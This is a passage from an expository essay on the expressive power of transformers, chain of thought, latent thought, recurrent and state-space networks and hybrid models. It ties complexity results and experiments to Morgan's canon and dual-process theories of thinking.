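Expert agreement is also an imperfect guide to the answer, as the fate of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some positive constant. Researchers then used the hypothesis to rank many other problems. If it was true, for instance, no algorithm for finding k mutual friends in a large network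 could be much faster than trying every group of k people.

In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow discussed a stronger version of the hypothesis along with other unproved assumptions. He conceded that nobody could be completely confident in them but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. In October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes both versions of the hypothesis. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof of another assumption on Fortnow's list, the Unique Games Conjecture.

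The new algorithm's exponent grows as n log log n / √(log n), which is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of n. Ignoring constant factors, however, the exponent falls to half of n only when there are about 10^77 variables. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow stresses that the conclusions researchers drew from the hypothesis may still be true, although they have lost their support.

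Expectations can also be wrong in the other direction. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that multiplying two large n × n matrices takes only slightly more than n² steps. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the correct exponent is 9/4, so the problem is harder than those colleagues believed.

If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, constant-depth threshold circuits could track five cups. Padded transformers with a fixed number of layers and growing precision could too, by the exact results of Svete and colleagues. The scale would no longer separate four cups from five. No existing model would get better at tracking cups, since the theorems concern what some choice of weights could do.

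The reversal between the cup game and A^n B^n C^n would still hold, because it does not depend on the conjecture. Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is a special case of the cup game in which each 1 swaps the first two cups and each 0 leaves them alone. The cups end in their original order exactly when the number of 1s is even. AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, so they cannot track even two cups, but they can recognise A^n B^n C^n. The same argument proves that a transformer with fixed precision cannot track two cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass.

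## Chain of thought and the comparison with fast and slow thinking

A transformer that cannot track shuffled cups in a single pass may still manage if it writes down their arrangement after every swap. Language models can do this with a chain of thought, the intermediate tokens that a model writes before it answers. Each token takes another pass through all the layers, and each pass can use the tokens already written. The number of layers stays the same, but the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text.

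Many AI researchers liken answering without a chain of thought to fast, intuitive thinking in people, and answering with one to slow, deliberate thinking. If they are right, the length of a chain of thought might measure something close to reasoning in Morgan's sense.

### Five cups with the steps written out

Suppose the cups start in the order 12345 and the input lists five swaps.

| Step | Next swap in the input | Arrangement the model writes |
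|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second places | 21345 |
| 2 | Second and third places | 23145 |
| 3 | Fourth and fifth places | 23154 |
| 4 | First and fifth places | 43152 |
| 5 | Third and fourth places | 43512 |

The model needs only the previous arrangement and the next swap to write each new arrangement. There are 120 arrangements and ten possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every case.

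Finding the next swap is harder, because the model must match the number of arrangements it has written to a position in the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, do this with fractions. At the third step, the model computes 1/3 by averaging over three tokens, one of which counts as 1 and the others as 0. The third swap in the input also carries the fraction 1/3. Attention compares positions by a dot product, but multiplying the fractions would favour the first swap, whose fraction is 1. The model therefore turns each fraction *x* into the list (*x*, 1, −*x*, −1) and rescales it to length 1. The dot product of two such lists is 1 if the fractions are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so at the third step the model picks out the third swap.

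The same method works for any finite-state automaton, with the automaton's state in place of the arrangement. A transformer can therefore recognise any regular language by writing roughly one token per input token.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for circuits. Their transformer writes each gate's output as one token. The vector at each position lists the next gate's type and where to find its inputs. Attention fetches the input values, the layer's second stage combines them, and the model writes the result. That result enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so all the layers are available for computing the next gate. The circuit can have any depth, because the length of the chain depends only on the number of gates.

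Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine long series of rearrangements of five objects. Even shallow models learned the task with a chain of thought, but without one, the models mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five.

Each training example now included the intermediate arrangements, so the chain might have helped only by giving the models more to learn from. To check this, the researchers trained other models to output the same arrangements without ever reading them back. These models did worse than the chain-of-thought models on all three tasks that theorists believe to be serial. At moderate lengths, they did well on adding numbers and giving the remainder after division by seven, a task that circuits can do in parallel. So reading the steps back helped beyond the effect of the extra training data. Each model trained on a single input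 length, so it is unclear whether it would cope with longer inputs.

### How much power each length adds

The gain depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the input length n, on numerical precision and, in the proofs, on the type of attention. Averaging hard attention splits its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions and gives the rest none.

| Tokens written | What the model can recognise | Assumptions | Source |
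|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic in n | Only languages in AC0 | Softmax attention, constant precision | Li and colleagues |
| Logarithmic in n | Only languages in TC0 | Softmax attention, logarithmic precision without exponents | Li and colleagues |
| Linear in n | All regular languages, and none above the context-sensitive level | Averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision | Merrill and Sabharwal |
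| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve | Softmax attention, constant precision, a separate model for each input length | Li and colleagues |
| Unbounded | Everything a Turing machine can recognise | Averaging hard attention with arbitrary precision, or softmax attention with logarithmic precision | Kolaitis and Sengupta |

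A logarithmic chain adds little because a circuit can try every possible chain at once. Suppose the input has 1,000 tokens and the model writes ten more, each a 0 or a 1. For each of the 1,024 possible chains, the circuit checks whether every token is the one the model would have written at that point, and it takes its answer from the only chain that passes. This needs about a thousand times as many gates but hardly any more depth. A chain of 1,000 such tokens has 2^1,000 possibilities, far too many to try. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved only that logarithmic chains stay within logarithmic space, but they also found no specific reasoning problem that such a short chain would help to solve.

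Transformers can solve the cup game with a chain of thought whose length is linear in the input. Fixed-precision transformers definitely gain from the chain, because they cannot track even two cups in one pass. For transformers with logarithmic precision, the gain on five cups depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

A linear chain does not correspond to any Chomsky level. An ordinary program can simulate the model by storing the tokens written so far and recomputing each pass. This takes memory proportional to the input, so the model can recognise only context-sensitive languages. But Merrill and Sabharwal show that it cannot recognise every context-free language unless there is a general method for doing so in roughly quadratic time. The fastest known method is slower, taking about as long as multiplying two n × n matrices.

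Transformers with chains of thought of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P. Each pass takes polynomial time, so polynomially many passes do too. Conversely, a transformer can simulate each step of a Turing machine with one token, much as in the earlier proof by Pérez and colleagues. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class, though they say that so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

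Chain length has one clear advantage over circuit depth as a scale. Nobody has proved that TC0 differs from NC1, but Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that slightly longer chains can solve problems that shorter ones cannot. For example, a budget of n^1.1 tokens is strictly more powerful than a budget of n.

The argument starts from a much coarser gap, between n and n^9 tokens. Transformers and Turing machines can imitate each other with a limited slowdown, and a classical theorem guarantees that Turing machines solve more problems when they have enough extra time, so transformers can solve more problems with n^9 tokens than with n. If n^1.1 tokens were no better than n, adding filler to the inputs would show that n^1.2 tokens were no better than n^1.1, and so on past n^9, which would contradict that gap. The method works only for budgets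 at least as long as the input, and it does not identify a familiar task that needs the extra tokens.

Chain length also stays close to ordinary running time. A Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach a piece of data, while a normal computer can jump straight to it. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that a chain of thought can imitate a normal computer with little overhead. The chain is longer than the original computation only by a factor that grows as a power of the logarithm of the input length. Ranking problems by chain length is therefore close to ranking them by running time, a measure that applies to every kind of program, including both payroll and proof search.

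### Padding, looping and latent thought

Extra tokens help with serial work only if they carry results from one pass to the next. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues had a language model write a row of dots as long as a useful chain of thought, and it did no better than when it answered at once. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that a dot carries no intermediate result. The dots could all have been in the input from the start, as in the padded transformers of Svete and colleagues. Such padding can help with parallel work, but it does not let the model perform more steps in sequence.

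Looping a block of layers adds depth without adding text. If the model repeats the block about (log n)^d times on an input of length n, it can solve the same problems as circuits whose depth grows at that rate. These circuits include majority gates if the model's precision grows with n, but not if its precision is fixed.

Looping is one form of latent thought, in which a model continues its computation on vectors instead of words. Another form, called Coconut, feeds the model's final vector back as the next input, instead of a token as in a chain of thought. Unlike a token, which is one choice from a fixed vocabulary, a vector can hold the results of several calculations at once.

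*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares the two methods on calculations laid out as networks of small operations. For example, combining 64 rearrangements of five cups, two at a time, takes 63 operations but only six rounds. In the paper's analysis, chain of thought performs the operations one by one, so its length grows with the number of operations. Latent thought can perform a whole round at once, so its number of iterations grows only with the number of rounds.

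In general, with logarithmic precision, (log n)^k iterations of latent thought can solve exactly the problems that polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth (log n)^k can solve. A chain of thought with (log n)^k tokens can solve only problems that such circuits can solve at depth (log n)^(k-1). Latent thought is therefore strictly more powerful for a given k if the two circuit classes differ, which is also unproved.

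Xu and Sato also trained both kinds of model to combine 64 rearrangements of five objects. A looped transformer scored 100% with six loops and 0.8% with four, while chain-of-thought models scored 100% with 32 steps and 0.8% with 16. The lower score is about what random guessing among the 120 possible arrangements would achieve. A loop takes more arithmetic than a written step because it recomputes every position, but Xu and Sato argue that the two take similar time on modern hardware.

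Chain of thought has an advantage over latent thought when a task calls for random sampling, such as estimating how many settings of a group of switches satisfy at least one of several conditions. A program can try random settings and measure what fraction works, with refinements that keep the estimate accurate when few do. A chain of thought can run such a program because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. In Xu and Sato's definition, latent thought makes no random choices until it outputs a token. With polynomially many steps, chain of thought is therefore strictly more powerful if some counting problems have fast randomised approximations but no fast deterministic ones. This advantage comes from randomness rather than from the thoughts being in words.

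Latent thought does better than chain of thought when steps are few and the work divides into parallel parts, but worse when the answer is a random estimate, so neither method ranks above the other in every case.

A procedure can also run for many steps without adding much serial computation. Diffusion models, which generate many of today's images and some text, start from random noise and remove it a little at a time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) proves that if one pass of such a model stays within TC0, the whole process does too, even with infinitely many steps. Under the paper's assumptions, the output converges so fast that a fixed number of steps gives almost the same answer. The theorem requires a model that has learned to remove noise well. *LED* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2026) does not require this and lets the designer choose the weights. It shows that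 a diffusion model that can rewrite its tokens many times can solve every problem in NC1, even with a workspace of fixed size.

### Problems that need serial steps

Liu and colleagues use the theory to argue that serial computation matters for much more than cup games. Their serial scaling hypothesis holds that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and the prediction of physical systems, requires more steps in sequence, and that more parallel computation is not enough. They compare this to Sudoku. A group would finish an easy puzzle faster than one person because many blanks can be filled independently, but extra people help little with a hard puzzle, where each blank depends on others.

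They call a problem parallel if threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve it with a depth bounded by some power of log n, and inherently serial otherwise. The cup game is parallel, since logarithmic depth is enough. The hardest problems in P, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit, are probably serial. If parallel circuits could solve any one of them, they could solve everything in P, which most theorists doubt.

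The argument is strongest for simulated systems. Predicting a given cell of Rule 110 after many updates is one of the hardest problems in P, so under the usual conjecture no parallel shortcut works for every starting row. Colliding billiard balls can also simulate a computer, which makes their exact motion equally hard to predict in general. Liu and colleagues draw an analogy between a school math word problem and a circuit in which each number depends on earlier ones. But a typical problem has so few steps that a modern transformer could fit them into its layers.

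They also cite experiments by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, who gave a language model the same total number of tokens either as one long chain or as several shorter chains followed by a vote. The long chains did better on four sets of mathematics questions. In other experiments, a network with eight narrow layers controlled a simulated humanoid better than one with four layers that were each 16 times as wide.

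Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory concerns the worst case. Most instances of a serial problem may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough. The hypothesis still gives a good reason to care about how many serial steps a system can take, but it does not show that taking those steps is a higher kind of thinking.

### The case for calling it slow thinking

Psychologists have proposed many versions of the theory that there are two kinds of thinking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) traces one of the first explicit two-part accounts of reasoning to Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans in the 1970s. Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the idea famous under the names System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Many psychologists now prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes, because neither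 kind has to be a single system in the brain.

AI researchers took up the terms quickly. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, compares ordinary language models to System 1, and models trained to write long chains of thought, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, to System 2. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) makes the same comparison, but cautions that longer chains may help simply because each small step makes the correct answer more probable, whether or not the process resembles human thought.

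There are good reasons for the comparison. A single pass through the model takes the same number of steps however hard the question is, whereas written reasoning can continue for as long as the problem needs. Each written step can depend on the last, and the model can look back at what it has written. People, too, can give a quick answer or take longer and correct it. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People tend to think first that the ball costs ten cents, but working through the sums gives five.

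*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) reverses the comparison by treating human deliberation as a long chain of thought. Each step briefly occupies a workspace that the whole mind shares. A second task needs the same workspace and keeps interrupting the chain, which would explain why people deliberate badly while doing something else. On this theory, deliberation is a learned habit with no separate System 2 behind it. A follower of Morgan would then have no separate faculty to rank above the fast one, even if the resemblance to language models were exact.

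### Working memory and supposition

In Evans and Stanovich's (2013) account, Type 1 processes run on their own and supply a default answer, and Type 2 processes can intervene. They define Type 2 processes by their support for hypothetical thinking and their heavy demands on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information. They don't mention serial steps in defining either type. Hypothetical thinking requires decoupling, which means keeping a supposition apart from one's beliefs about the actual world. For example, someone who asks what would happen if a bridge closed must not start acting as though it had closed.

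Other features only tend to occur with these. *Dual Process Theory* lists many that psychologists have attached to the two types, including fast or slow, unconscious or conscious, and parallel or sequential. Even six such pairs give 64 possible combinations, and it is unlikely that only two of them ever occur. A process can therefore be sequential without being Type 2.

A chain of thought meets the working-memory condition only loosely. The written tokens serve as a memory, but they can run to thousands of words. Human working memory is small, and its limits are part of what makes deliberation hard. The text is more like the pencil and paper a person uses to reduce the load on working memory when multiplying nine-digit numbers.

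The formal theory groups together chains that differ in whether they involve decoupling. A chain that assumes the opposite of a theorem, derives a contradiction and then drops the assumption contains a supposition, while the list of cup arrangements contains none. Both chains might have the same length, and the results about logarithmic, linear and polynomial chains would then apply equally to both. A scale based on Evans and Stanovich's definition would have to take into account what the steps represent.

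Long serial work can also be rote. A person could compute thousands of updates of Rule 110 from a list of eight cases without knowing what the pattern was for, yet Liu and colleagues use predicting it as their first example of an inherently serial problem. Some evidence suggests that much of the practical benefit of chain of thought comes from such rote work. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes research that divided the benefit into planning, which turns a question into a formal problem, and execution, which carries out the symbolic steps. Much of the benefit came from execution, which ordinary symbolic software still did better than the language models.

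Fast processing can be subtle. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* describes how clinicians recognise a pattern in a patient's condition without working through it, because long practice has made the rules implicit. In the formal theory, threshold circuits of constant depth can divide one long number by another, so division belongs to TC0, although a person has to do it on paper, one digit at a time. A task that people do slowly and deliberately may therefore need very little serial depth in a machine.

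Some psychologists doubt that the human distinction is firm enough to carry over to machines. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich's paper, argues that the model they end up with looks much like a theory with a single kind of process. If that is right, the comparison could show at most a difference in degree.

The comparison also assumes that the written steps produce the answer. The theorems show that some setting of the weights would use the steps, but not that a trained model will. If a single pass can solve a problem, a model could settle on the answer first and write a plausible explanation afterwards. Li, Liu and colleagues mention that worked examples in a prompt can improve a model's answers even when the reasoning in them is wrong, which suggests that content matters less than it appears to. This is only indirect evidence about the steps a model writes, because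 it concerns the examples the model reads.

The cup game allows a more direct test. Suppose a researcher changes the third arrangement from 23154 to 32154 before the model continues. A model that relies on its written steps should apply the remaining swaps to the altered order and finish with 42513, while one that worked out the result some other way could still give 43512. If a game is too long for a single pass, a model that always gets it right must be passing information through its tokens. Even then, the model might not use the tokens the way a reader would interpret them, because any consistent code for the 120 arrangements would work as well.

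## Transformers and recurrent networks that each do what the other cannot

A recurrent network can track five cups without a chain of thought because it can store their arrangement in an internal state that it updates with each token. But that state has a fixed size, so the network cannot keep everything it reads, whereas a transformer can look back at any token in its context window.

A recurrent network of fixed size can recognise (AB)^n on inputs of any length, and so can a transformer with a fixed number of layers in a single pass. Under the same limits, only a transformer can find a given item in a long list, and, if TC0 and NC1 differ, only a recurrent network can track five cups. One design would rank above the other if it could do everything the other can and more. If each can do a task that the other cannot, the two are incomparable.

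### Tracking and counting with a fixed number of neurons

A recurrent network can imitate any finite-state automaton by having one neuron for each pair of a state and a letter. Each neuron switches on only when the automaton is in that state and reads that letter, and the neuron that switches on determines the next state. Tracking five cups this way takes 1,200 neurons, however long the game lasts. Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, proved that two common kinds of recurrent network with fixed precision recognise exactly the regular languages, just as finite-state automata do.

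Other recurrent networks can count. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, compared the LSTM and the GRU, two gated designs that researchers often treated as nearly equivalent. An LSTM can add 1 to a stored number or subtract 1 from it. A GRU replaces its stored number with a weighted average of the old value and a new one between −1 and 1, so the number stays in that range and cannot serve as an unlimited counter.

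A small LSTM trained on A^n B^n with n up to 100 recognised the language up to n = 256, while a small GRU trained on the same range accepted strings with one B too many as soon as n passed 38. On mixed test strings, the LSTM scored 100% for A^n B^n and 98.6% for A^n B^n C^n, and the GRU scored about 87% for each. An LSTM with a fixed number of bits is still a finite-state automaton, but this matters little in practice, since it can count exactly to more than 16 million using a 32-bit floating-point number.

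Some classical automata are already incomparable, meaning that each can recognise languages the other cannot. A machine with counters, which has no place of its own in the Chomsky hierarchy, can recognise A^n B^n C^n, which no pushdown automaton can. But Weiss and colleagues show that if it reads each symbol only once, it cannot recognise strings whose second half mirrors the first, which a pushdown automaton can.

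### The bits that a lookup needs

Suppose a network reads a list of N bits and then the position of the bit it must report. There are 2^N possible lists. If a recurrent network's state holds fewer than N bits, it has fewer than 2^N possible states, so two different lists must leave it in the same state. These lists differ somewhere, say at position 17. If the next input is 17, the network gives the same answer for both lists and is wrong about one of them.

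*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) proved this bound without relying on any unproved conjecture, and it holds for every recurrent design, however the network updates its state. For example, a network with 128 units of 64 bits each has 8,192 bits of state, so it must fail on some longer lists.

A transformer with one layer can do the same lookup, and the size of its vectors need only grow with the logarithm of N. Bhattamishra and colleagues give each position its own vector, whose dot product is at least 3/4 with itself and at most 1/4 with any other position's vector. The query is the vector for the requested position, so the item at that position gets the highest score. Softmax spreads some weight over the other positions, but multiplying all the scores by a large enough factor keeps at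 least three quarters of the weight on the right one. For 1,000 positions, a factor of about 16 is enough.

Counting bits also shows that a recurrent network checking whether the second half of a string repeats the first needs a state that grows with the input. This task is in AC0, near the bottom of the circuit scale. A recurrent network with a fixed-size state can therefore do some of the hardest tasks in NC1 but not this easy one.

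A transformer stores vectors for every token, so its memory grows with the input. This may make the comparison seem unfair, but Bhattamishra and colleagues reply that researchers usually compare language models with the same number of parameters, regardless of how much memory they use while running. That is a reasonable practical choice, but the incomparability then depends on which resource the theorist holds fixed. A recurrent network whose state could grow with the input would not face this bound.

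They also trained models to look up items in lists of 20 to 400 symbols. A one-layer transformer of width 64 became nearly perfect within a few thousand training steps. Recurrent models with up to six layers and a width of 256 got worse on lists longer than 100, even with ten times as much training.

The same study found a weaker separation in the opposite direction. A small recurrent network can check whether two kinds of brackets, nested at most two deep, are matched in an input of any length, but a one-layer transformer must be larger for longer inputs. A small two-layer transformer can also handle any length, so this result separates recurrent networks only from one-layer transformers. The cup game separates recurrent networks from transformers in general, if the usual conjecture holds. The separation needs no conjecture for transformers with fixed precision, which cannot track even two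 cups.

### Copying strings and searching phone books

To copy a whole string, the network must also keep all the information in the string. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a recurrent model whose state is ten bits too small for a random string copies the string correctly less than once in 1,000 attempts. A transformer can copy by finding where the last few tokens it wrote occur in the input and writing the token that follows them there. This method can fail if a run of tokens repeats, but in a random string of 300 letters, the chance that any run of five letters repeats is under 1%.

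Jelassi and colleagues compared transformers with Mamba, a recurrent design introduced in 2023, at about 160 million parameters each. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. They appeared to have learned the lookup method, because their accuracy began to fall when the researchers planted repeated runs of five or more letters.

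The difference also appeared in models trained on ordinary text. When asked to find one person's number in a phone book with 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. In a related test of copying text, the larger Mamba models had enough bits of state to hold the input but still did worse than the smallest transformer. The bound on memory therefore cannot fully explain the difference, and the Mamba models must also have used their memory poorly.

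Mamba's disadvantage disappeared when the item to search for came before the list. The recurrent models could then ignore everything that didn't match, and they worked perfectly on lists longer than those in training, while some of the transformers did worse. Searching a list can therefore favour either design, depending on whether the question comes first or last.

### Recurrent models that cannot track five cups

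Mamba is a state-space model, a type of model designed to train as fast as transformers. An ordinary recurrent network applies a nonlinear function at every token, so it has to finish one step before starting the next. A state-space model updates its state linearly, which lets hardware combine the steps in parallel. At each step, Mamba multiplies each number in its state by a factor that depends on the current token, then adds a new term.

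Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that the design that allows this speed also limits what the models can compute. The product of many numbers is the same in any order, and constant-depth threshold circuits can compute it. Mamba and S4, an earlier state-space model, therefore stay within TC0, as does a transformer's single pass. If TC0 and NC1 differ, neither Mamba nor S4 can track five cups, although both are recurrent in form.

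They then trained several designs to combine sequences of operations and recorded the fewest layers each needed to exceed 90% accuracy. An ordinary recurrent network needed one layer at every length tested. When the order of the operations mattered, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences. This held even for one set of operations that constant-depth circuits can handle, so the need for more layers did not begin exactly where the theorem puts the boundary.

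Mamba thus falls short on both of the tasks that separate transformers from recurrent networks, but it is not weaker than transformers in every respect. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) found that transformers and state-space models have "overlapping but distinct strengths", with state-space models better suited to some simpler kinds of state tracking.

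### Linear networks that can swap

Later research showed that a linear network can track five cups if its update mixes the numbers in its state instead of scaling each one separately. DeltaNet is one such design. If its state is two numbers, 3 and 7, the strongest mixing update in its original form turns both into their average, 5, and the information about which was which is lost. Doubling one coefficient makes the update exchange them, giving 7 and 3, so the network can represent a swap of two cups as a single step.

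Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, ranked the newer designs by computational power. Transformers and Mamba are at the bottom, because they can solve only problems in TC0. DeltaNet and the similar RWKV-7 can solve some problems at least as hard as any in NC1. Nonlinear recurrent networks rank higher because they can solve some of the hardest problems solvable in logarithmic space. None of these levels has been proved strictly more powerful than the one below it.

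The same study explains why engineers might not choose the most powerful type of network. For inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, circuits of logarithmic depth take about 16 to 20 steps. DeltaNet would need roughly three times as many, and a nonlinear network would probably need 256 to 400. But in training experiments, only the nonlinear networks did well at deciding whether two points in a graph were connected.

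This ordering concerns sequential computation. All these recurrent designs are still limited in lookup, although the limit can be high. In one recent model with seven billion parameters, a single recurrent layer stores about 8.8 million bits, enough in principle for more than 500,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. An attention layer in a comparable transformer stores nearly 500 times as much for an input of 32,000 tokens.

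### Hybrids and a task that needs both abilities

That model is Olmo Hybrid, which has three DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Olmo Hybrid* that such a combination can do more than either kind of layer alone. Their example is a program that stores a long list of bits and five variables, each giving a position in the list. The program swaps the variables' values many times, then looks up the bit at the position that the first variable now gives. A hybrid can use its recurrent layers to follow the swaps and its attention layers to fetch the bit. Under the usual conjecture, a transformer cannot follow the swaps in one pass, and a recurrent network cannot store the list if it is long enough.

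| Task, for inputs of any length | Transformer, one pass | Mamba | DeltaNet with swaps | Hybrid of attention and DeltaNet with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an item in a list | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Track five cups | Only if TC0 = NC1 | Only if TC0 = NC1 | Yes | Yes |
| Look up an item at a position that swaps have changed | Only if TC0 = NC1 | No | No | Yes |

Small trained models behaved much as the theory predicts. The hybrid stayed almost perfect on the combined task at every length tested, while the transformer and the recurrent network got worse. Without the doubled coefficient, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57% at the longest length, where guessing gives 50%. Several widely used hybrids, including Qwen 3.5, lack the doubled coefficient.

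At full size, Olmo Hybrid matched a comparable transformer's score on a broad multiple-choice test with 49% fewer training tokens. This is good evidence that the design works, though it only weakly supports state tracking as the reason for the improvement. The researchers used computer code to illustrate the hybrid's extra power, yet after the main stage of training it scored 17.1 on coding tests, compared with 19.6 for the transformer. After further training, the hybrid led by less than a point.

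Other work examines what attention and recurrence each contribute to a hybrid model. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), researchers let a hybrid read a text, then erased either its attention memory or its recurrent state before it continued. They concluded that the model cannot retrieve particular items from its recurrent state. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) argues that the recurrent layers still help with retrieval by building the query that attention uses.

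### When neither explanation is lower

Suppose a language model reads a long story in which five people keep trading coins, and it correctly names who ends up with the gold one. It may have kept a record of who held each coin and updated it after every trade, or it may have looked back and found a late sentence that mentions the gold coin.

Morgan's canon favours the running record, which has a fixed number of possible states, if "lower" means needing less memory, and the lookup if it means needing less circuit depth. If one explanation counts as lower only when the other can do everything it can, neither is lower and the canon favours neither.

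The choice between the two models of food-hoarding birds is similar. One model keeps running preferences, and the other keeps a list of remembered retrievals. A scale based on memory ranks the first below the second, as psychologists do. But a fixed-size state can also support computations that a single lookup cannot, so a process that stores less is not lower in every respect.

The canon doesn't choose between incomparable explanations, but this matters less because they are often easier to test. If one ability includes another, success at the simpler tasks fits both explanations, and a researcher may want a rule for choosing between them. The tracking and lookup explanations each predict a failure that the other does not. A researcher could rewrite the story so that no late sentence mentions the gold coin, or ask about a detail that a record of the trades would leave out. With a hybrid,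 the researcher could also erase one of its memories and see whether the answer changes.

### Profiles of animals and networks

Researchers who study animal minds have made a similar case against a single scale. In 2020 Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton proposed comparing animal consciousness along five dimensions: the richness of perception, the richness of evaluation (how good or bad things feel), unity at a given moment, continuity over time, and awareness of oneself. Each species would have a profile across these dimensions instead of being ranked as more or less conscious than another. Morgan's method of variation had already allowed species to have much the same kind of profile across mental faculties.

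A profile of a neural network might include the size of its lasting memory, the number of steps it can take in sequence and its access to earlier input. These dimensions have an advantage over those for animals because theorems connect each of them to tasks that a network can or cannot do. Birch and colleagues had to choose their dimensions by judgment and look for experiments that might measure them. But they were asking about experience, and no theorem about lookup or state tracking applies directly to experience.

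Comparing systems by profile also means that fewer pairs can be ranked. One system ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If five dimensions varied independently and without ties, only one pair in 16 could be ranked. Real abilities may be correlated, which would raise that share, but adding a dimension can never reduce the number of incomparable pairs.

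A list of separate abilities can also leave out how they combine. If two networks ran side by side without exchanging results, one could track the swaps and the other could search the list, but the network doing the search would not receive the position to look up. A profile would need to record how the parts interact as well as what each can do.

### Whether a higher system restores the ranking

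The theorem supports ranking a hybrid above both of its parents, but not the further claim that the scale therefore has a top. Tracking and lookup both rank below the hybrid, yet neither ranks above the other. A hybrid can also use either method, so an observer who knows its rank still cannot tell which one it used for the coins.

The hybrid is not clearly the most powerful design either. It can be parallelized about as well as a transformer, so it probably cannot solve every problem that a nonlinear recurrent network can. The nonlinear network cannot do the long lookups that the hybrid can, so these two designs are also incomparable, though this again depends on an unproved conjecture.

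Chain of thought does more to restore a ranking, since it places the transformer above the recurrent network when both can write at length, although neither ranks above the other in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier theorem shows that a transformer that writes a chain of polynomial length can solve every problem in P, which includes everything a fixed-size recurrent network with logarithmic precision can do in polynomial time. Writing more text does not help the recurrent network with copying, because everything it writes after reading the input depends on what its state has kept.

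A better defence of the canon is that a partial order still allows some comparisons, such as ranking lookup alone below lookup combined with state tracking. If a hybrid answers a question that attention could have answered by finding one sentence, then under the canon researchers should not also credit the hybrid with tracking the story. Success on the combined task with long inputs would justify the stronger claim. The canon is sound as a way to design controls, since researchers can use it to identify which simpler process to exclude.

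Some attributions can be ruled out without Morgan's scale or any other ranking of faculties. For example, a recurrent network with 8,192 bits of state cannot be keeping an exact copy of a random list of 10,000 bits, because its memory is too small.

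## What a network can express and what it learns

A network may learn to compute much less than its architecture can express. The standard example is parity, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A transformer can compute parity, given enough numerical precision and the right weights, but training rarely finds weights that still work on strings longer than those in the training data. Researchers call success on such strings length generalisation.

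### A transformer built by hand

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, designed a two-layer transformer that computes parity. Its position vectors encode each position as a fraction of the string's length, and whether the position is odd or even.

1. Attention in the first layer averages over all the tokens, which gives the fraction that are 1s.
2. The first layer's second stage compares this fraction with each position's own and marks the position that matches.
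3. Attention in the second layer checks whether the marked position is odd or even.

In the string 10110, three of the five bits are 1s, so the network marks the third position. Three is odd, so the answer is "odd". The network classified strings of up to 1,000 bits without error.

However, the network's confidence falls as strings get longer. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that, in transformers that meet certain smoothness conditions, changing one of n symbols alters the output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. The outputs for "odd" and "even" are therefore almost equal on a long string. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each vector to a standard spread, can restore the network's confidence by magnifying small differences. The small constant that practical implementations include to keep the calculation stable limits this effect.

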